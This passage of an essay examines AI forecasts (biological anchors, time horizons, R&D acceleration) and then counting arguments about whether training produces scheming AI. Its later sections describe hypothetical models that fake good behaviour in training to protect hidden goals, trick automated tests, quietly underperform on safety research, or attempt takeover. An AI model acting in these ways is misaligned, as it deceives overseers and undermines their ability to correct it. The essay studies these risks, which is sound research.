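On the same panel, Hassabis compared the internet to the coal and oil that fueled the Industrial Revolution. He said that a few years earlier, researchers would have discussed whether AI needed a body or a simulated world to learn abstract concepts, but there turned out to be another way. That way worked because of what people happened to write down, and no theorem about networks implies that it would.

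Some data are also not enough to determine the right function, no matter how much there is. The computer vision researcher Pietro Perona told the panel that correlations are enough for prediction, but that learning what causes what requires experiments. For example, weather records show that the barometer falls before a storm. A network can use those records to predict storms without learning whether pushing the needle down would cause one. Language models can read about past experiments, but a new question may require a new experiment.

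### A forecast based on the size of the brain

Another argument compares a network's parameters with the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has between 100 trillion and a quadrillion of them. According to a 2023 profile of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reposted by Magzter, AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years.

Reaching the same number would matter only if the number determined ability. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a much more careful estimate. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her main estimate has four steps:

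1. A brain performs very roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. Allow ten times as many for the model, because the architectures of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain.
2. Existing networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter in each forward pass, and matching human speed takes 0.1 to 10 passes per second. A model with 10^16 operations per second would then have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra centered her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses.
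3. Use a scaling law to estimate how many rounds of feedback a model of that size needs in training.
4. Multiply by the length of each round, which might be a second for predicting the next word, or years for skills whose results take that long to appear.

In symbols, the training computation is

F × H × K·P^α

where F is the number of operations per second of the model's experience, H is the length of a round in seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K and α come from the scaling law. The median answer ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on H. Even the low figure amounts to about 30 million years of experience at 10^16 operations per second.

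Cotra also considered other biological quantities, such as the size of the human genome. Its three billion letters take up about 750 megabytes, and a model with one parameter per byte would have about 400,000 times fewer parameters than her central estimate. The parameter count therefore depends heavily on which biological quantity the model is meant to match.

She then projected computing prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. Cotra's median date for when somebody could afford the training was 2052.

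### How the forecast fared

Cotra moved her own median forecast to 2040 in 2022. By 2026, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which attributes the error in Cotra's original forecast mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 percent.

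Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimize a system that nobody has built yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. It had to grow by about twelve factors of ten, which takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one. When John Crox put updated figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the model gave 2030.

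The size of the brain mattered much less. If Cotra's figure for it was ten times too high, and the training data needed shrank in proportion, training would take a hundredth of the computation. The forecast date would then be less than four years earlier at the growth rate she expected, and two years earlier at the actual rate. Most of the forecast was therefore an extrapolation of trends, and the brain estimate only set the amount of computation they had to reach.

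Nobody knows yet whether Cotra's estimate of the number of parameters needed to match human ability is right. If GPT-5.5 has 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters, as estimated, it has 0.5% to 5% of her central figure, which puts it near the bottom of her range or below it.

Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a source of rough limits on the date. 2052 has held up better as a latest plausible date than as a best guess. But this limit still assumes that training a brain-sized model would work, so it is a much weaker kind of limit than the one on storage.

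### What equating synapses and parameters assumes

A one-to-one comparison assumes that a synapse and a parameter hold similar amounts of information. Trained transformers store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. For synapses, LeCun's calculation used 32 bits, while Bartol and co-authors estimated 4.7 bits in 2015 from the sizes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus. The wiring can hold information too. If a synapse could connect to any of the brain's 86 billion neurons, specifying which one would take 36 bits. Real neurons mostly connect to others nearby, so the true figure is lower. In an artificial network, however, the architecture usually fixes the wiring, so the wiring stores nothing about the data.

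The comparison also assumes that a network uses each weight about as often as a brain uses each synapse, which Cotra puts at 0.1 to 2 firings per second. A convolutional filter of 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights, but applying it across an image of 224 by 224 pixels replaces about 450,000 separate connections. The visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, leave most of their weights unused for any given token. Cotra acknowledges that the ratio of computation to parameters is only a rough pattern among existing networks, and that designers can depart from it.

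Finally, equal numbers of parameters and synapses imply equal ability only if both systems learn equally well from their data. An untrained network with 100 trillion parameters can't do anything useful. A person lives through about a billion seconds in 30 years, so a brain has at least 100,000 synapses for every second of experience, whereas Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens of text for every parameter. Learning rules that work under such different conditions may have little in common.

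### More facts in fewer connections

Hinton used the same numbers to argue that machines may already learn better than people. Fortune (2023) reported that he estimated the technology behind ChatGPT had 500 billion to a trillion connections, at most a hundredth as many as the brain, but thought GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. In an interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he inferred that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

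A network with a trillion parameters can probably store more facts than a person remembers. At 2 bits per parameter, it would hold 250 gigabytes. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers about a billion bits, or an eighth of a gigabyte. Both figures are rough, but the first is 2,000 times the second.

But how much a learner knows also depends on how much it has seen. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 50 years would read about 3 billion tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has seen about 5,000 times as much text, so it could know far more than any person even with a worse learning algorithm.

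The number of examples needed is a better test of the algorithm, and the evidence suggests that the brain needs fewer. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and found that they stored only half as much after 100 appearances of each fact as after 1,000. People often remember a friend's birthday after hearing it a few times.

On the MIT CBMM panel, Hinton objected to comparisons of this kind. He said researchers used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a blank network, although the undergraduate brings a great deal of prior knowledge to any new task. If one compares the undergraduate with a trained language model, the difference in how many examples they need is much smaller.

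That correction is fair, but it concerns a different kind of learning. When a language model learns a task from a few examples in its input, its run-time state changes but its weights stay the same. Training on trillions of tokens put the knowledge that makes this possible into the weights, and Hinton's argument was about that training.

One could reply that evolution gave the undergraduate equally long training, but the size of the genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. Its 6 billion bits come to less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per synapse, so genes can't set the strength of each synapse individually. They can provide a rough wiring plan and rules for learning, and the rest has to come from experience.

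Hinton's comparison supports him if a "better" algorithm is one that stores more facts per connection, but not if it is one that needs fewer examples.

Hinton also mentioned that developers can make many copies of a digital model that behave identically, an advantage that doesn't depend on the number of connections. The copies can process different texts at the same time and combine their weight changes, which helps explain how one model can learn from 15 trillion tokens. He suspects that this form of intelligence uses too much energy to have evolved.

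### Fewer connections than a brain

A sceptic can treat models' smaller number of connections as proof that they must be far behind people. Fortune's article says the smaller number would seem to put ChatGPT at a major disadvantage, then gives Hinton's reply.

Even among animals, having at least as many neurons as a human does not ensure human ability. In 2014, Herculano-Houzel and co-authors counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain. About 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, so where the neurons are and how they connect matter more than the total.

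The argument also fits badly with what models did in 2026. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time, as Cotra reported on her blog Planned Obsolescence. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The leading companies don't disclose how many parameters their models have, but the argument would require these models to have around 100 trillion, more than six times the top of the range estimated for GPT-5.5.

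Counting a model's possible states can show that it is too small for a task. A model with 10 million 16-bit parameters has 160 million bits, so it can't hold the details of the 10 million invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's largest dataset, which come to 476 million bits. It would have to look most of them up. Any ability that depends on remembered facts needs enough storage, and every task needs an architecture that can express a solution. But if a model has enough storage, the count doesn't show whether training will succeed.

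### Forecasts from measured progress

Cotra's recent forecasts start from what models can do rather than from the brain. One measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026, she predicted that the best horizon for software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, though the 95 percent interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long. Cotra then raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours.

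The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had also used time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds programmers up. They assumed that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after one doubling and 3 after the next.

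In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made this kind of measurement for a whole company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

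Five days later, the AI Futures Project published a much shorter forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They asked when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. Several methods gave similar dates:

| Method | Predicted date |
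|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Progress comes from more computation and better algorithms, so if computation grows as before and overall progress doubles, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments and labor. If both matter equally, the speed-up in labor is the square of that factor, or four to nine. Allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, she arrived at about ten. Anthropic's staff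 informally reported about twelve. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

These forecasts also rely on the weak assumptions that the trends continue and that faster progress on well-defined tasks carries over to messier ones. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

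The forecasters have also been wrong recently. Less than three months before the November update, even the fastest version of the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4 percent. But forecasters can discover within months that they misjudged the speed of research, and then correct the forecast. None of the methods in the table depends on how many parameters Anthropic's models have.

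## Counting possible goals to predict how an AI will behave

Forecasts of AI's abilities do not predict how it will use them. Several well-known arguments that AI will do harm start from the number of goals it could have.

The most closely studied of these concerns scheming, which some researchers call deceptive alignment. A scheming AI behaves well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs, so that it can pursue some other goal. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a model somewhat better than humans. He assumed that developers train the model with standard methods on long and varied tasks, that it pursues its goals coherently, and that it understands how its training works.

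Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model will collect them if its goal is gold coins or the reward itself. A model whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible over the next thousand years may also collect them, if it predicts that training would otherwise change that goal. The developers see the same behavior in all three cases. The third model's strategy, called scheming, may fail because training keeps adjusting the weights even while the model behaves well, which could change its goal anyway. Carlsmith considers this one of the main reasons to doubt that scheming would help a model achieve its goal.

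### The strict argument and the hazy one

The first version of the counting argument goes:

1. To do well in training without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins or something that closely accompanies them.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal.
3. So there are many more possible schemers that do well in training than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, training will produce a schemer.

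Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it. The last step works if training is equally likely to pick each of the models counted, and he sees no good reason to assume that. He imagines 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps would cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. He also compares training to a man choosing a restaurant. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the man may go to a Mexican one because he likes the food better.

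The hazy counting argument does persuade Carlsmith. On this argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, scheming deserves substantial probability. The number of goals still matters. For example, Carlsmith gives little weight to the idea that a model might behave well because it wants its developers to get a raise, since that requires one peculiar goal. He admits that the argument is informal and that he cannot yet break it into more rigorous parts.

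### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks always overfit. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalize, because only a network that generalizes has to give the right answers on new inputs.

One example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that fit the 992 examples, only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 gets at least half of the other problems right. Training can't be equally likely to pick any of these functions, because then the network would almost certainly not have learned addition.

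Networks that overfit badly are also easy to construct, but training normally avoids them. Goldstein and co-authors produced some by training on an objective that rewarded wrong answers on held-out data. These networks labeled nearly all the training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, whereas networks trained the ordinary way labeled 98.5 percent of new examples correctly.

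This objection defeats the strict argument. In the overfitting case, the premises about numbers are true but the conclusion is false, so a larger number of schemers is not enough to make a schemer likely.

### Dividing the same possibilities differently

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possible outcome equal probability when one has no reason to favor any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. The table shows four ways to divide them for the model that collects gold coins.

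| How one lists the possibilities | Number of items | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| It schemes, or it does not | 2 | 50% |
| It wants coins, wants something that accompanies coins, wants reward, or schemes | 4 | 25% |
| The same, but with 997 different long-term goals for the schemer | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| The same again, but with 9,000 different things that accompany coins | 9,999 | 10% |

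The model and its training are the same in every row. Listing more schemer goals raises the probability from 25 percent to nearly 100, and listing more things that accompany coins lowers it to 10 percent.

Carlsmith replied that people can't do without some reasoning of this kind. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and there is no other evidence, it seems right to give each person a probability of about 1 in 1,000. That is a fair challenge to anyone who rejects the principle completely. But the people in a town are already separate units, and exactly one of them is the murderer. Goals have no such natural units, because "paperclips" can count as one goal or a thousand, depending on how finely one divides it, for example into steel and brass paperclips.

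Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network stores its goal in a separate place, where any goal from the list could be swapped in. They see a goal as a summary of a system's behavior. Carlsmith answered that someone who books a flight because they want to go to New York has a goal in a stronger sense than that, and that an AI could too. Even if he is right, researchers would still have to find out which goals training tends to produce.

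### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher whose work Carlsmith's report discusses, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, not functions. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he gave the example of data points that lie on a straight line. The line is a single function, but a huge number of programs compute it, because you can add useless bits to the shortest one.

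Suppose we write programs as strings of 10,000 random bits. A program that computes the line needs 50 particular bits, and the rest can be anything. A program that memorizes the points needs 1,000 particular bits to store them, whatever it does on other inputs. The first kind then makes up 2^−50 of all programs and the second only 2^−1000. Counting programs therefore gives the correct prediction that the learner will find the line.

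So the overfitting objection does not defeat this version. Real networks behave somewhat similarly, since simple functions tend to have larger volumes. But the argument now depends on what share of well-performing weight states belong to schemers, which nobody knows. Turner (2024) makes this criticism in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, saying that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the weight space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. He reports that Hubinger agrees nobody understands the weight space well enough to do that.

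A reply to Turner's essay pointed out that Hubinger and others had never endorsed counting functions. But Hubinger had explained the argument in a talk by asking how many models belong to each class, so his critics had some reason to take the count literally.

Turner's conclusion is also narrower than his title. He argues that scheming is implausible in a model that learns to predict text and then gets light training to be helpful, and he explicitly excludes models trained to act autonomously. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks, which is closer to the case Carlsmith had in mind.

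### Whether simplicity favors schemers

If training tends to produce simple functions, that could make scheming more or less likely. A schemer can have any long-term goal, so training could give it the simplest one, while a non-schemer needs a goal that matches what developers reward. Carlsmith thinks the schemer's simplicity advantage is real but probably tiny. Any capable model has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward, so its goal only has to point to a concept it already has. Pointing to one of 2^50 concepts takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

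A small share of the parameters could still change the odds greatly. If training picked weight states in proportion to their volume, each bit a schemer saved would double its chances relative to a non-schemer's, and saving 50 bits would multiply them by about 10^15. But a schemer also has to work out when to pretend and whether an apparent chance to escape is a trap. If that took 60 bits, the schemer would need 10 more bits than the non-schemer overall, making the non-schemer about 1,000 times as likely. Nobody has measured either number, and training may not follow volume this closely.

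Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantages of this additional reasoning substantially outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay objected that any very capable AI can already plan and deceive, so a schemer would not need new machinery to do so. If so, a schemer would take fewer extra bits to specify, but it would still spend time on reasoning that other AIs can skip.

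Belrose and Pope also parodied the simplicity argument, but this parody doesn't work. They argued that a preference for simplicity should lead to overfitting too, because an overfitted network could give the same answer to every new input, which is very simple. As Carlsmith noted, such a network isn't simple, because it has to fit the training examples as well as switch to a constant answer for new inputs.

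They also cite evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly. A schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with something. Such evidence could in principle settle the matter, but the existing experiments are about simple functions. A schemer pursues the same goal throughout, and nobody knows whether a tendency toward smooth outputs makes that kind of plan less likely.

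### What remains of the hazy argument

Belrose and Pope argue that the hazy argument fails for the same reason as the strict one, because it also spreads probability over a vague set of "ways" to become a schemer. Networks could also overfit in many ways, but it was a mistake to expect overfitting for that reason.

Carlsmith accepts the parallel but replies that the expectation was reasonable at the time. Someone who knew nothing about how networks train should have given overfitting a substantial probability, even though networks turned out not to overfit as a rule. He also doubts that the result tells us much about scheming. If Bob went golfing last week in a city with ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses, that suggests he likes golf, but not that he avoids the most common kind of restaurant. Similarly, to get from "networks generalize" to "networks don't scheme", one has to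 name something that training prefers and show that schemers lack it.

This reply answers the objection, because giving scheming some weight doesn't require giving every goal the same weight. But the hazy argument gives no way to decide whether the probability should be 5 percent or 50. Carlsmith also agrees that real evidence about what training tends to produce would quickly outweigh the argument.

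Others reply that overfitting is rare only because researchers spent years learning to prevent it, and that nobody has done the same for scheming. The history only partly supports this, because the convolutional networks that Zhang and colleagues trained did well even without the usual measures against overfitting.

A better reply is that a test on held-out data reveals overfitting within minutes but wouldn't reveal a schemer, which gives good answers whenever it believes it is being trained or tested. More training data doesn't rule out schemers either. Each new addition problem rules out all but 1 in 19,999 of the functions that still fit, but a competent schemer would solve the new problem too. The long record of networks that do well on held-out data is therefore weaker evidence against scheming than Belrose and Pope suggest. This makes scheming harder to rule out, but it doesn't make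 scheming more likely.

### Possible minds and likely minds

A broader version of the argument counts all possible minds. As Gyges recounts, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 about the minds whose design fits into a trillion bits. He argued that any claim about all of them has up to 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false, so we should not assume that all intelligent machines would be kind or that all would be hostile.

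That is sound advice, and it doesn't involve probabilities. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* similarly claims that one could in principle design one AI to make paperclips and another to be nice. A single example of each would prove it. This matters because it rules out the comforting idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must have good goals, but it leaves open which kind of AI people will build.

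In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the much stronger claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. Gyges takes this to be a counting argument, since such extreme odds make sense if one imagines drawing at random from an enormous space of possible minds.

Gyges compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare to have evolved. The protein that lets people see green would almost never form by chance from loose amino acids. But it is about 96 percent identical to the one for red, so a few mutations can turn one into the other. Similarly, developers start from existing models and human-written text, and change the weights step by step.

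The comparison is a good answer to the argument that friendly AI is out of reach because most possible minds are unfriendly. But natural selection acts on whether a protein works, the property that creationists consider too rare, whereas training acts on what a model does in training and affects its motives only as far as they change that behavior.

*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, relies on this difference. Its short answer is that "there are many ways to perform well in training". An AI that learns to paint a barn red may come to care about smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks, and any of these would lead it to paint the barn. The page also uses the example of evolution, which selected people for having children, though hardly anyone tried to have hundreds of them when sperm banks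 made that possible.

The evolution example is a real case rather than a count of possibilities. An optimization process produced creatures with motives of their own, which makes unintended goals in AI more plausible. But it is only one case, and many parents do care deeply about their children, so it cannot justify "vanishingly unlikely". The list of things a barn painter might care about cannot justify it either, unless someone shows how probable each of them is.

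### What training rewards

Researchers can study which goals training produces by changing the training and observing the result. Langosco and co-authors trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When they put the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go to the coin. A vast number of strange rules fitted the training levels both before and after this change, so counting them could not have predicted either result. However, the agent was far too simple to scheme, and the same fix may not work on a model that understands its training.

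Some of the most serious warnings about AI do not depend on counting goals. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI could take over. One of his worries is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, which can teach them to game the grading.

Suppose a model can't solve 5 percent of its programming tasks but could trick the automatic tests into accepting fake solutions. It gets full reward for those tasks if it cheats and none if it admits failure, so training favors cheating even if there are only two kinds of model. Researchers can check how often the tests accept fake solutions, whether models exploit this, and whether better tests stop them. It is harder to check whether a much more capable model would seize power to secure its reward. A model that did so only for the reward would not be a schemer in Carlsmith's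 sense, but it could be just as dangerous.

Comparing models can help too. Suppose a developer gives two models the same coding tasks, describing the work sometimes as safety research and sometimes as capabilities research. One model does equally well under both descriptions, while the other does worse whenever the work is described as safety research, and its output doesn't disclose this.

That result would show that training can produce a model that does worse work than it could and hides this. It would not show that the second model seeks power, since the model might hold back for another reason, such as ethical doubts about the tasks. Both models have the same number of possible goals, so that number couldn't explain why only one held back.

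### Rejecting the count does not establish safety

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their objection to counting doesn't support such a low figure. If the strict argument had raised someone's estimate from 5 percent to 25, dropping it should bring the estimate back to 5. Lowering it further to 0.1 percent requires evidence that training works against scheming. They briefly offer some, such as the preference for smooth functions, but it is too indirect to justify that much confidence.

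Carlsmith's report also contains arguments about the path training takes, which don't depend on how many finished models of each kind are possible. A model might acquire a long-term goal early because the goal happens to correlate with reward, and later understand its training well enough to protect that goal. Or, once a model understands its training that well, turning it into a schemer might be the easiest way for gradient descent to raise its reward. Both arguments are speculative, but the overfitting example does not refute them.

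Counting can just as easily produce a flawed argument that AI is safe. On this argument, an AI that tried to take over the world would almost certainly fail, because many steps would have to go right and there are far more ways for such a plan to fail than to succeed. This gives every possible series of events the same weight, although a capable AI would choose its steps carefully and might try again after a failure. Anyone who rejects the strict counting argument for scheming should reject this one for the same reason.
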